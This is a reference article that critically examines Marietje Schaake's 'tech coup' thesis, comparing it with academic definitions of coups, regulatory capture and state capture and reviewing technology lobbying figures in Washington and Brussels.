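# The "Tech Coup" Thesis: Have Technology Companies Captured Democratic Institutions in the AI Era?

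## What the tech coup thesis claims

"Tech coup" is a name for a shift of power from democratic governments to technology companies. The Dutch politician Marietje Schaake used it as the title of her September 2024 book, *The Tech Coup: How to Save Democracy from Silicon Valley*. Schaake sat in the European Parliament for a Dutch liberal party from 2009 to 2019 and worked there on trade, foreign affairs and technology. She then moved to Stanford University, where she became international policy director of the Cyber Policy Center and a fellow of the Institute for Human-Centered AI. According to Princeton University Press's page for the book, she argues that technology companies resisted regulation for decades under the cover of "innovation" and then began to take power from governments.

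She was at first enthusiastic about technology. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting the Tech Coup*, that her hopes peaked in the summer of 2009, when Iranians rose up after a presidential election and she had just won her own seat. Technology gave the protesters a voice, but it also let others hack their devices and spy on them. Over the following years, the tools of repression became cheaper and more sophisticated. She concluded that technology will not serve democracy unless somebody deliberately makes rules to ensure that it does.

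### What she means by "coup"

The coup Schaake describes does not happen on a particular date, unlike an ordinary coup, in which somebody seizes the government, usually by force, and people know by the next morning who is in charge. When Hendrix asked what the word referred to, she answered "the power grab or the erosion of power" that democratic governments suffer in relation to an "ecosystem" of technology companies. A power grab requires somebody to take power, whereas erosion can go on for decades without anyone intending it, as ministries sign contracts that each seem sensible. Schaake uses both ideas, and some of the disagreement about her thesis probably comes from readers who notice only one of them.

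The ecosystem Schaake describes includes social networks and online shops, but also companies that sell spyware, build data centres or develop microchips. In Stanford HAI's *The Tech Coup* (2024) she named NSO Group, whose Pegasus program breaks into phones, and Clearview, which sells facial recognition. Neither is a giant, but anyone who can pay for Pegasus gets abilities that used to belong to intelligence services, and can turn them on judges, journalists or political opponents. Security companies attack hackers across borders in the name of defending their clients. Elon Musk's decisions about who in Ukraine could use his Starlink satellite internet are another example. Size helps, but the criterion, as she explained in Project Syndicate's *Marietje Schaake Says More…*, is whether a company makes or controls technology that affects people's rights or the role of the state.

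That is partly why she doesn't call for breaking up the biggest companies, which surprised her interviewer in Futurepolis' *A complete(-ish) guide to keeping Big Tech in check*. She said competition law already permits breakups and she would be happy to see them happen. But competition law is an economic tool, and she is concerned about harm to democratic oversight.

The word "coup" rather suggests a common plan, but the thesis covers companies as different as chip designers and spyware vendors, which need not share one. In most of her cases, a company takes a decision with public consequences and no accountable body can properly check it. Some cases don't quite fit even that description. GCN Press' *Should We Regulate Big Tech?*, a review of the book, retells her story of a data centre that Google built in Texas in 2019. Google used a pseudonym, and residents learned only after the law granting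 a tax break had passed that their lawmakers had given it to Google. Elected lawmakers took that decision, but residents lost the chance to object in time. That is a real loss of democratic control, though a smaller one than losing the decision itself.

She also thinks American conversations about technology and democracy turn too quickly to social media and disinformation. Those matter to her, but she is more concerned with who runs the less visible infrastructure underneath, who secures it, and who decides how much land, water and electricity it may use. In the book, she quotes President Joe Biden telling technology leaders in 2021 that the private sector owned and operated most of America's critical infrastructure.

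### How governments lose their grip

At the core of the thesis is a loop, which Schaake set out step by step in 2025 on the podcast Computer Says Maybe. It begins with restraint. In GZERO Media's *Is Silicon Valley eroding democracy?* she said that Democrats and Republicans alike had kept their hands off technology companies because they believed this would lead to the best outcomes. The industry had a phrase that kept the belief alive, namely that regulation stifles innovation. It became so ordinary that she often caught herself opening her own arguments with an assurance that she didn't want to stifle any. (Her answer on the substance is that Europe lacked a Silicon Valley long before it had much technology law, and that scarce capital and a fragmented market explain more.)

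Meanwhile the same governments felt that they had to digitise. Technology companies encouraged them, saying that a state that didn't was stuck in the Middle Ages and wasting its citizens' money. Europeans had "missed the boat" on the first generation of internet companies and feared missing it again with AI, so they took up new technology without asking who would govern it. In practice, she said, "digitization essentially meant privatization", because governments mostly paid companies to analyse their data and run the systems of tax offices, universities and hospitals, when they could have hired engineers and built their own.

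The government then loses expertise. Once a company runs a system, the people who understand it work for the company. Much of the data and information becomes proprietary, so officials can't easily find out how their own ministry's service works. When a new technology arrives a few years later, or the system needs changing, nobody in the ministry knows how to do the work. The easiest course is to hire a company again, quite possibly the one that already runs the system. Each contract leaves even less expertise in-house, which makes another contract more likely.

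Schaake objects to outsourcing government work partly because it gives companies decisions that belong to governments. A company has to make a profit, please its shareholders and outcompete its rivals, whereas a government has to balance the claims of different groups on a limited budget. Outsourcing can also weaken accountability. Schaake told Stanford HAI that police in many places are not allowed to hack into a suspect's device, so they hire a company to do it and can then say that the police don't hack. A journalist who files a freedom-of-information request may find that the contractor kept poor records or regards them as a trade secret. She proposes holding companies that act for a government to the same duties as the government.

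The police example doesn't fit the loop very well, though. The state gained power indirectly, through the hacking company, rather than losing power to it, and this came at the expense of the citizens whom the original ban protected. Schaake is aware of this (she speaks of governments that hide behind companies), but it means her thesis covers two different problems: companies escaping the state, and the state using companies to escape its own rules.

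One example she has used more than once, and calls boring, is the Dutch tax authority's outdated IT system. Replacing it was supposed to take six years, which turned out not to be enough. Meanwhile, the authority spent heavily, partly on consultants, to keep the old system running. Parliament can still pass tax laws, but it shouldn't expect the authority to carry them out until the new system works. Outdated software can therefore stop an elected majority from putting a tax change into effect.

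This case is strong evidence for one half of the thesis, that missing competence can limit a parliament's options, but little evidence for the other, that companies usurp decisions. No company usurped one here, and Schaake doesn't claim that one did. She told Futurepolis that the fault lay much more in blind trust that the technology would work, neglect of the government's own talent, and recognizing the problem far too late. A single tax office also can't establish the loop in general. That would require following many agencies over many years and finding that those which outsourced more lost more of their expertise, and then bought more because of it.

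Governments can break the loop by hiring their own technologists. Alix Dunn, the host of Computer Says Maybe, brought up the US Digital Service, an in-house team of government technologists that appears in the book as an example of what more agencies could have. Dunn added that the incoming Trump administration had since destroyed it.

Schaake also makes a claim about motive that is harder to support. On the podcast, she said the belief that governments can't innovate is "not accidental", because it has been so useful to Silicon Valley. She may be right, but a belief can be useful to people who did nothing to spread it, and officials may form this one on their own after seeing a government IT project fail.

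### What she does not claim

Schaake told Albergotti (2024), in *Former European Parliament member and tech critic talks AI*, "This is not a book against technology. It's a book for democracy." In FARSIGHT's *The Tech Coup*, an interview from early 2025, she called herself a liberal and readily agreed that private companies are better equipped than the state to develop and maintain digital systems. She compared them with drug makers, which produce life-saving medicines but are regulated. She thinks the market has overreached and that governments can restore the balance.

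She told Futurepolis that her book criticizes democratic leaders as much as the industry, if not more, and that "these companies have simply taken the space that they've been given." She doesn't trust governments with unlimited technological power either. She considers spyware an illegitimate product, but finds it worse when democratic states believe they can use it to their own benefit. She told Albergotti that Europe protects personal data partly because people remember how it was abused. The persecutors of the Jews in the Second World War had used personal information against them, and some of her colleagues in Parliament had grown up under communist rule, where the Stasi, the East German secret police, kept profiles on dissidents.

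The word "coup" is an awkward fit for all this. If elected governments of all parties willingly handed over functions for decades, a sceptic can call the result delegation, perhaps bad delegation, that the same governments could undo. Schaake partly agrees, since she wants them to undo it and thinks their purchasing power gives them the means. Futurepolis objected that Microsoft earned about $500 million from US federal contracts in fiscal year 2023, or 0.2% of its revenue, and knows that the government can't really manage without many of its services. Schaake replied that governments can still change the contracts and could drop a supplier after three serious failures. That is true, but the more accurate her loop is, the less this remedy can do, because a government that no longer understands its own systems will find it hard to threaten to leave a supplier.

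She acknowledges that governments do regulate technology companies. The European Union has passed the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act for online platforms, and the AI Act. She told Hendrix that these laws were steps in the right direction, and that it would take five to ten years to know whether they had worked. Her complaint was that they hardly address who gets to decide, which she calls the power question. They deal with liability, competition or privacy and leave democratic control to follow as a side effect.

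### How the claim hardened

The book appeared about six weeks before Donald Trump won a second term as president. Chicago Booth Review's *Can Democracy Coexist with Big Tech?* (2024) summarized it as describing a coup that was fast approaching the point of no return. Still, the coup in the book was mostly a matter of absent governments. Schaake told Albergotti in October 2024 that when she used to give the hypothetical example of a technology CEO who puts all his money and his platform behind a political agenda, people said she watched too many movies, but by then she could cite Musk as a real example.

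In January 2025 the heads of several of the largest companies sat near the front at Trump's inauguration, and Musk took charge of the so-called Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a programme to cut down the federal government. Schaake then changed her language, telling FARSIGHT that the companies "are using state power to also dismantle the state". In *Q&A with Marietje Schaake on the Tech Coup and Trump*, an interview for the legal journal Just Security, Rosen asked whether a tech coup was under way in the United States. Schaake answered, "Unfortunately, yes," and added that it might be going beyond a coup. A new edition of the book followed in September 2025, according to Ingram Academic's *The Tech Coup* (2025). GCN Press quote a passage in which she writes that the word *coup* "may not quite cover the full extent of the takeover". The passage describes the remaking of the US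 government as ongoing, so she must have written it after the inauguration.

She gave Rosen three pieces of evidence, which are not equally strong. She said Musk was taking over state institutions without a democratic mandate. JD Vance, while still a candidate for vice-president, had threatened that America might withdraw its security guarantees if the EU regulated Musk's companies more heavily. And Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had asked Trump to treat European competition fines as a trade barrier. Zuckerberg's request is lobbying, though unusually ambitious. Vance was a politician acting for a company's benefit, and his threat is little evidence of who influenced him. Only Musk looks like a company owner exercising public power in person, and he was given that power by a president whom voters had just elected.

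On Computer Says Maybe, she responded to that last point. She said she would fully accept it if the Trump administration used its majorities to pass laws, because that process has checks and balances. She objected to a government that declines to regulate and asks companies how to reform the state. In the same answer, she distinguished the systemic coup described in the book from a direct one that she said people could now watch in real time.

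The two coups need different explanations. The loop explains how a government without expertise comes to depend on its suppliers, but not why a president would invite company owners into the government, which he could do without any loss of expertise. Kolbe-Guyot's *Book Review* begins its case for reading the book with Musk at DOGE and the CEOs at the inauguration, and many people must have come to the book because of those events. But they are poor evidence for the slow process that most of the book is about, and a reader could accept either coup and reject the other.

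By the spring of 2026 Musk had left the government. The Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore asked her whether this changed anything, and she answered that the problem was structural and had been urgent before Trump's re-election (Carducci, *From currency to defence, from rights to politics*). She conceded that it was difficult to see where the power really lay, and whether Trump was using the billionaires or they were using him. Either way, in her view, citizens lose. That may well be so, but if the president is using the companies, power has passed from the law to the president rather than from the state to business, and "tech coup" would be the wrong name for it.

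A year earlier she had attributed the companies' conduct to "naked capitalism" rather than any political doctrine. By now she wondered how much of it was opportunism and how much came from people who would like to replace elected leaders with CEOs. She also talked more about Europe, and said its reliance on American cloud services, satellites and AI was undermining its sovereignty. Among European laws, she singled out the Digital Services Act as an important exception to the weak regulation she complained about, mainly because it makes platforms more open about their algorithms.

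The thesis now also has a shorter, popular form. The episode description for *An EU-perspective on America's Approach to AI with Marietje Schaake* (Klonick, Frazier and Schaake, 2026) refers to "a handful of tech giants" and a "rule of code" that replaces the rule of law. It leaves out the small firms that Schaake had insisted on including in 2024.

AI became the leading part of her argument in the autumn of 2026. *Who Governs AI?*, Virtual Routes' announcement of her talk on Europe's choices, raises the question of who sets the rules as AI reshapes economies and societies. In November she told Ortega (2026), in *La IA pone en riesgo las democracias tal y como las conocemos*, that AI is putting democracies as we know them at risk. This goes further than what she told Carducci in the spring, that AI could either attack or defend democratic institutions, depending on its design, its use and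 who controls it.

### Older names for parts of the claim

The term "tech coup" covers several things that political scientists and economists name separately. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. State capture goes beyond a single regulator, with private interests shaping a state's basic laws and policies to their advantage. Quasi-sovereign power is a company's ability to make binding decisions that states normally reserve for themselves. Structural power is the influence a business has without lobbying, because governments need its investment, products or skills.

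Schaake's loop mainly describes how structural power grows. The events of 2025 look more like state capture, if they are capture at all, and Pegasus and Starlink raise the question of quasi-sovereign power. The political scientist Ian Bremmer also addresses quasi-sovereign power in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question*, where he recalls sketching three possible futures some years earlier. In one, technology companies displace governments as the main sovereigns of a global digital order. In another, states take back control.

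Companies can gain such power in several ways. They lobby lawmakers and supply much of the expertise lawmakers rely on (Schaake proposes giving parliaments their own independent experts). They and their owners spend money on elections. They try to shape the rules for AI while officials in Brussels and Washington are still writing them. They also sell governments systems that are hard to give up, make their own decisions that bind the public, and strike deals directly with those in office.

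## What would count as a coup, as capture or as ordinary influence

Political scientists have a fairly settled definition of a coup. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) compared the definitions in 14 earlier studies and defined a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell still uses this definition for the list of coups that he and Thyne keep up to date.

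Each part of the definition rules out something that resembles a coup. The attempt has to be illegal because lawful pressure on leaders is common wherever people are free to organize. In 2008, for example, a Thai general advised the prime minister to step down after huge protests, and Powell and Thyne don't count that. The plotters have to come from inside the state, since otherwise revolutions and foreign invasions would count. They have to act openly because governments often invent plots to justify repression. And the target has to be the chief executive. In December 1964, South Vietnam's military leaders dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested politicians, but they left the president in office, so by this standard it wasn't a coup.

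The slow shift of power described in Schaake's book meets none of these criteria. Ministries normally outsource their computer systems legally. Some companies have dodged the law, and Stanford Social Innovation Review's review of the book retells how Uber used a tool called Greyball to show non-existent cars to people using its app near police stations. But Uber was trying to evade officials, not replace them. Much of what Schaake objects to is also hidden rather than overt, such as Google's use of a pseudonym in Texas. The companies are outside the state, and none of them tries to unseat a head of government in her cases.

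Musk's months at DOGE come closer to a coup, because he worked inside the government and in public view. But the president had put him there, and Musk wasn't trying to remove the president. A critic who thinks the two of them exceeded the law would be describing a self-coup, in which a leader in office seizes powers that the constitution doesn't give him. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups as well, and dropped 52 of them from their list of candidate events.

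Other scholars use looser definitions. Some of the 14 studies allow civilians or even mercenaries as plotters, and several leave the tactics undefined. However, Powell and Thyne found little debate about the target, which most scholars take to be the state's main leader. The tech coup most clearly fails to meet this part of the definition.

### Does a coup need a plan?

Schaake uses "coup" in her title as a metaphor, not as a coding rule for a dataset. The more serious objection is that the metaphor is misleading, because readers will assume that somebody planned the takeover and broke the law to carry it out.

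Kolbe-Guyot had a similar reaction at first. When technology executives scrambled for the new administration's favour in early 2025, she thought this contradicted the idea of a coup and looked more like "a strategic cozying up". Over the following month, evidence grew that Musk and other unelected people could end spending programmes and push out civil servants, and were ignoring security procedures. She then decided that "corporate coup" was exactly right. But she was persuaded by people deliberately using public power and disregarding the rules, which is what the objection takes the word to imply. Her reasoning supports using the word for DOGE, but gives little support for applying it to thirty years of outsourcing.

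The natural reply is that the outcome matters more than the intent. If a private system wrongly stops somebody's benefits and no official can explain why, that person is harmed whether or not anyone planned it. Coup researchers also avoid judging motives where they can. Powell and Thyne chose the seven-day rule over one based on the plotters' motives because coup leaders almost always claim to be acting for democracy and freedom, and outsiders can rarely check whether that's true.

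This is a good reason to ignore motives, but somebody still has to have done something. If the outcome were enough, "coup" would apply to any government that got worse at its job while a company got better at it. It would also apply to a country whose voters wanted less regulation and got it. Stanford Social Innovation Review complains that Schaake criticizes politicians but spares the people who keep electing them. A sceptic could add that if voters keep choosing hands-off governments, the result is a policy they chose. (That would be too quick, since hardly anyone votes on the basis of cloud contracts.)

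Intent also affects the remedy. Removing a few powerful people should undo much of the shift if they planned it, but will change little if nobody did. In 2026, after Musk had left the government, Schaake said roughly that such departures change little. By her own account, then, "coup" describes most of the problem badly, though the problem may still be serious.

Some critics dispute her facts more than her choice of word. New York Journal of Books' review of *The Tech Coup* objects that she faults companies for not encrypting messages, when WhatsApp already does and governments press companies not to. It also accuses her of implying that platforms hardly moderate content, although the major ones took down almost 6 billion posts in the second half of 2020. The correction is fair if the review reads the book accurately. But the number could just as well support her thesis, because a company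 that removes posts on that scale makes an enormous number of decisions about speech. On Capitalisn't, a Chicago Booth Review podcast, she said that technology companies already decide what people can say about any political situation and change their terms all the time.

### Proving regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a more modest charge than a coup, and researchers have argued for decades about how to prove it. The classic statement of the idea is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out.

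Stigler began with the fact that the state can coerce people and companies can't. Every industry therefore has a reason to want the use of the state's power to tax, forbid and compel. Stigler thought companies would usually want rules that keep out new competitors rather than money, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then take a share of it. Voters would reject many of these rules if they voted on each one, but that would take far too much time, so they elect representatives with wide discretion.

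One of his tests used American weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. He expected a state to allow heavier trucks if its farmers owned many of them, if its railroads mostly carried goods over long distances (where trucks were weaker competitors), and if it had good roads. He fitted the equation

W = a + bF + cH + dR

where W is a state's weight limit, F the number of trucks per 1,000 farm workers, H the average length of a railroad haul and R the percentage of roads with a high-quality surface. All three factors worked in the direction he expected. Together they explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. There was also more direct evidence. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed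 with the railroad, only half the load of a truck that served one.

The Texas and Louisiana rules are hard to explain without the railroads. The equation is weaker evidence of capture, because it also fits competition among several groups, none of which has captured anything. Railroads did better where farmers had fewer trucks, and everyone was concerned about the state of the roads. ProMarket's fifty-year retrospective on the article lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses.

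Stigler held that one should deduce a law's real purpose from its effects, specifically from who gained. The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss make the fullest attack on this reasoning in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They quote the economist Roger Noll's answer that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They compare the usual evidence of capture to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son. The police should talk to the son, but the argument doesn't prove that he did it.

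They set three standards for a claim of capture. A claimant should define the public interest specifically enough that others could show the definition to be wrong. The claimant should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited isn't enough. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter Carpenter wrote alone for the same book, lists other reasons why a decision may match an industry's wishes. For instance, lawmakers may be representing their constituents, or the industry and the public may happen to want the same thing.

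Carpenter and Moss apply their standards even to the most quoted evidence in the field, an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railroad regulator. He predicted that the older such a commission got, the more it would tend to take the railroads' view. The letter doesn't show that this happened, though scholars and senators have cited it ever since as proof of capture.

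Suppose a parliament drops a rule on AI after companies have lobbied against it. To call this capture under the three standards, one has to argue that the rule would have served the public, which people may well dispute when the technology is new. One also has to show that the lobbying made a difference, since the rule might have died anyway because of, say, a change of government. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standards will miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think false accusations are currently far more common.

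Stigler was mainly concerned with industries that want regulation, whereas the companies Schaake writes about mostly want less of it. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for cases where companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. They find a claim of corrosive capture more plausible when a regulator loosens the rules on its own than when elected lawmakers do, because voters can punish lawmakers. Schaake made much the same distinction when she said she would accept the Trump administration passing laws with its majorities.

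*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) raises the opposite concern, that companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape any new law written specially for technology, and that such laws end up protecting established firms. Dickinson would rather have courts apply old, general rules about fraud or harm. If both kinds of capture are possible, a suspicious observer can find capture whichever way a decision goes, because a strict law protects the big companies from newcomers and a lax one saves them money. That makes evidence of what the companies did more important.

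Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the industry has made a regulation less useful but the public is better off with it than with nothing. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with the regulation scrapped or completely replaced. So evidence that companies weakened an AI law doesn't by itself show that the law is worthless. The same book discusses cultural capture, where officials come to see the world as the industry does. The belief that regulation stifles innovation is an obvious candidate, but Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that companies deliberately spread it for their own benefit.

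### State capture

In the 1990s, the former communist countries were writing most of their basic economic laws at once, and some companies paid to have those laws written in their favour. Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann called this state capture in *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000). They distinguished it from administrative corruption, where a company bribes officials to bend an existing rule, and from influence, where a company shapes the rules without paying anyone privately.

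A 1999 survey measured state capture by asking managers at nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries whether private payments to lawmakers, ministers, judges, central bankers or parties had significantly affected their business. *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's submission to South Africa's public inquiry into state capture, summarizes the results. In the countries with the most capture, firms that made such payments grew more than twice as fast as other firms, but the business sector as a whole grew less than half as fast as in countries with little capture. These are correlations, and fast-growing firms may have had more money for bribes. Still, the managers' answers about particular payments are better evidence than most accusations of capture have.

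By this original definition, most of what Schaake describes would be influence, and very little would be state capture. The concept has since broadened. Hellman and Kaufmann told the inquiry that capture can be legal, since an elite that writes the laws can legalize its own methods, and gave lobbying and campaign finance as examples. Dávid-Barrett describes capture as narrow groups taking control of how public policy is made. In *State Capture Matters*, Kaufmann adds that politicians and parties can also be captors. In his index of 172 countries, capture is relatively more common than ordinary corruption in rich countries.

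Kolbe-Guyot credits Schaake as the first to show how extensively technology companies have already captured the state. That may be right under the broader definition. But because that definition doesn't require a bribe, it doesn't clearly separate capture from successful lobbying. Telling them apart again requires something like Carpenter and Moss's standards.

A high level of capture in the United States now isn't enough to show that today's technology giants caused it. In Kaufmann's analysis of a 2004 survey of executives in 104 countries, capture was already much higher in the United States than in Scandinavia. Facebook was founded that year, so the executives can't have had mainly today's giants in mind.

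### Four other descriptions

If "coup" fits badly, several other descriptions might fit better, and they lead one to expect different things.

The least dramatic explanation is ordinary competition between interest groups. Technology companies lobby, but so do publishers, banks, trade unions and privacy campaigners, and technology companies often lobby against each other. If this is all that is happening, the companies should lose fairly often, particularly when the public is paying attention or when they disagree among themselves. A long series of important wins against united opposition would count against this explanation.

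Structural power is harder to see. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in every market democracy. Governments need investment and jobs to stay in office, and they can forbid companies to do things but can't order them to invest, so officials look after business without being asked. Bethany McLean, a co-host of Capitalisn't, made a similar point when she told Schaake that the market was a third player besides governments and companies, one that creates constant pressure for profit and isn't bound by any democratic process. Schaake replied only that the whole book was a critique of this, and McLean said afterwards that the answer didn't satisfy her.

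If Lindblom is right, we should expect governments of all parties to hold back even where companies hardly lobby, and most of all where they depend on the companies most. We should expect them to act more freely when they have another supplier, or when the company needs their market more than they need the company. Structural power can be just as important as capture, but it can't meet Carpenter and Moss's third standard, because the industry may not have done anything.

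In a third description, a few very rich people hold the power. In *Oligarchic sovereignty* (2025), a collection of six essays, Atal, Taggart and colleagues argue that men like Musk, Jeff Bezos, Peter Thiel and Zuckerberg use their personal wealth and their control of satellites and cloud computing to get around states. They compare these men to the chartered companies of the early modern period. Scholars disagree about whether any of this amounts to sovereignty. Cohen (2025), writing in the Fordham Law Review, distinguishes the oligarchs' current project from their ordinary attempts at capture, which protect the ways they already get richer. She thinks they are now rebuilding financial and administrative institutions to control them more directly.

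In that case it should matter a great deal who owns a company. A firm with one dominant owner should sacrifice profits to suit his politics much more often than a firm with thousands of ordinary shareholders. Luigi Zingales, a host of Capitalisn't, thought that people at the highest levels care more about power than money, and suspected that a Saudi prince had kept his stake in Twitter for that reason. His co-host McLean thought the two were impossible to separate. If she's right, it will be hard to infer an owner's motives from his decisions.

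The last possibility is that state and company are merging. In a passage quoted by GCN Press, Schaake writes of a "merger between American politics and narrow business interests" that sidesteps the rule of law. Bremmer has described something similar. A merger also resembles state capture as Ismail (2025) says it is usually understood today, as close collusion between the executive and a small group of outsiders, usually wealthy businesspeople. But in a merger the state gains power too. Bradford (2026), in *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order*, observes that the companies scholars call "new governors" have also become central assets for governments. Kolbe-Guyot thinks Schaake's book neglects how the United States uses its technology companies to increase its control at home and its influence abroad.

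In a merger of government and companies, each side should do the other favours. The government would defend the companies against foreign regulators, and the companies would give it services or information it couldn't easily get otherwise. The government would also treat friendly companies better than unfriendly ones. In a coup by companies, by contrast, a president shouldn't be able to punish them.

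Different descriptions can fit different cases, or the same company in different years. A single one is unlikely to explain both a Dutch tax office and Musk at DOGE.

### Four tests

Zingales told Schaake that he fears the state more than companies because it can put people in prison, a concern that any test has to deal with. If the government takes control of the technology companies, it also gets their data, and it may use that data no better than they did. He pointed out that the spyware Pegasus is dangerous mainly because governments use it. He thinks regulators are easily captured, and he would rely more on making companies liable in court for the harm they do. He also reminded her that democracies make bad decisions, such as the American restrictions on stem-cell research.

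Schaake agreed that nothing guarantees a good rule. But if an accountable public body makes a bad one, people know how to change it, while they have no procedure for changing a company's decision. This seems to me the best argument in the exchange, and it doesn't depend on the word "coup".

 It shifts the question from whether a decision was good to who made it and whether anyone can undo it.

The four tests below build on that exchange and on the definitions above. They are this reference's own, and no published source uses them in this form.

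- Displacement: did a company make a decision that the law gives to a public body?
- Causation: did the company's action change the outcome?
- Accountability: can the public find out about the decision and contest it?
- Reversibility: can the public body take the power back at a tolerable cost?

The displacement criterion replaces the unseating of a president with something companies could realistically do. The causation criterion loosens Carpenter and Moss's third standard by dropping the need to prove intent. The accountability and reversibility criteria come from Schaake's answer to Zingales and apply to governments as much as to companies.

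The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states, is a useful test of these terms because it has nothing to do with computers and the argument about it is mostly over. Congress created the board in 1938. By 1971, as Stigler noted, it had not let any new airline into the main long-distance market. At Senate hearings in 1975, a Justice Department official blamed the way the board used its discretion, and said that regulators generally used theirs to favour the companies they were supposed to regulate. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the board's control of routes and fares, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

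The airlines benefited enormously, but there was no displacement, because a public body made the decisions using powers the law had given it. Causation is less clear. Carpenter and Moss think this is probably the closest any American case comes to meeting their standards, and even here they consider the proof that the airlines intended and caused the policy elusive. The board might have protected the airlines partly because its members sincerely believed that competition would ruin the industry.

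The board was reasonably accountable, since a rejected airline knew who had rejected it and senators could question officials in public. The arrangement was also reversible, although reversing it took forty years. Congress could abolish the board's powers without the airlines' help because the airlines didn't run the board's systems or employ the only people who understood them.

So the case is at most one of regulatory capture, and it passes three of the tests that a real transfer of power to companies would fail. Passengers may still have paid too much for decades, since a government can keep all of its powers and use them badly. The tests only establish who holds a power and how firmly.

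## Lobbying and the supply of expertise

Lobbyists try to persuade the people who make laws, but those people still have to vote for a law or sign it. Lobbying therefore doesn't displace a public decision in the sense of the four tests, and the difficult question is whether it gets companies laws that they wouldn't have got otherwise. Most accounts start with spending, because companies declare it every quarter in Washington and about once a year in Brussels, but spending is a poor guide to what they get in return.

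### Spending in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

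Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). That was barely more than the $5.8 million it spent a year earlier, when it was ahead of Amazon at $4.4 million and Google at $3.6 million (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). The growth comes mostly from AI companies that used to lobby very little. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026).

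It's risky to compare POGO's total directly with Meta's figure. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives second-quarter totals of $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI, or $4.42 million together. POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the same companies and quarter, which is more than a third higher. POGO may, for example, have added payments to outside lobbying firms. Both counts show rapid growth.

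Six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, more than one for every two of Congress's 535 voting members, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* reports that across all industries, more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI at least once in 2025. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

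Public Citizen found that software and services companies accounted for only 30% of these lobbyists, so the numbers alone don't show a technology takeover. The other lobbyists worked for health care, media, finance, manufacturing, defence and other industries. Some of these industries want the same things as the technology companies, but others buy from them or are in dispute with them. Newspapers and film studios, for example, want to be paid when AI companies train models on their work.

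### Two totals for Brussels

Two totals are cited for spending on technology lobbying in the European Union, €151 million and €73 million, but the difference does not mean that spending halved. Both figures come from the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which compile what companies declare in the EU's lobby register.

The larger number, from October 2025, covers all 733 digital industry organisations in the register (TechCentral.ie, 2025). Stieffatre (2025), in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, puts the same total at €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, and adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI had recently arrived in Brussels. The smaller number comes from LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) and covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that declared at least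 €1 million each. About half of the industry's declared spending therefore comes from some 700 smaller organisations, which spend an average of roughly €110,000 each.

In the 2026 league, 173 companies and associations from all industries declared €1 million or more, and together they spent €381.75 million. Technology spent the most of any industry, at €73 million (about 19%), but finance was close behind with €66.75 million (17%), followed by energy with €52 million (14%).

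Big business in general is spending much more on lobbying in Brussels, and technology's share has grown less dramatically than the campaigners' headlines suggest. The technology companies in the league have increased their budgets by 58% since 2020, compared with 49% for the whole group of 173. Calculated from LobbyControl's figures, technology's share of the total was about 18% in 2020 and has since grown by about one percentage point.

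These figures depend on what companies declare in a voluntary register that has no real sanctions for false entries. Companies declare their budgets in bands, and LobbyControl uses the bottom of each band, so it thinks its total is too low. But some declared budgets are too high. After the two groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the register's staff had €2.45 million added and more than €45 million removed. LobbyControl left out another 16 entries in 2026 because their budgets seemed implausibly large for organisations without a Brussels office.

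### Meetings, associations and friendly research

Most lobbying money pays for staff, who ask officials for meetings. The digital industry had 890 full-time lobbyists in Brussels in 2025, up from 699 two years before, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. In the first half of 2025, companies declared 232 meetings with members of the European Parliament and 146 with the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. The Commission meetings averaged slightly more than one per working day. AI rules were often on the agenda.

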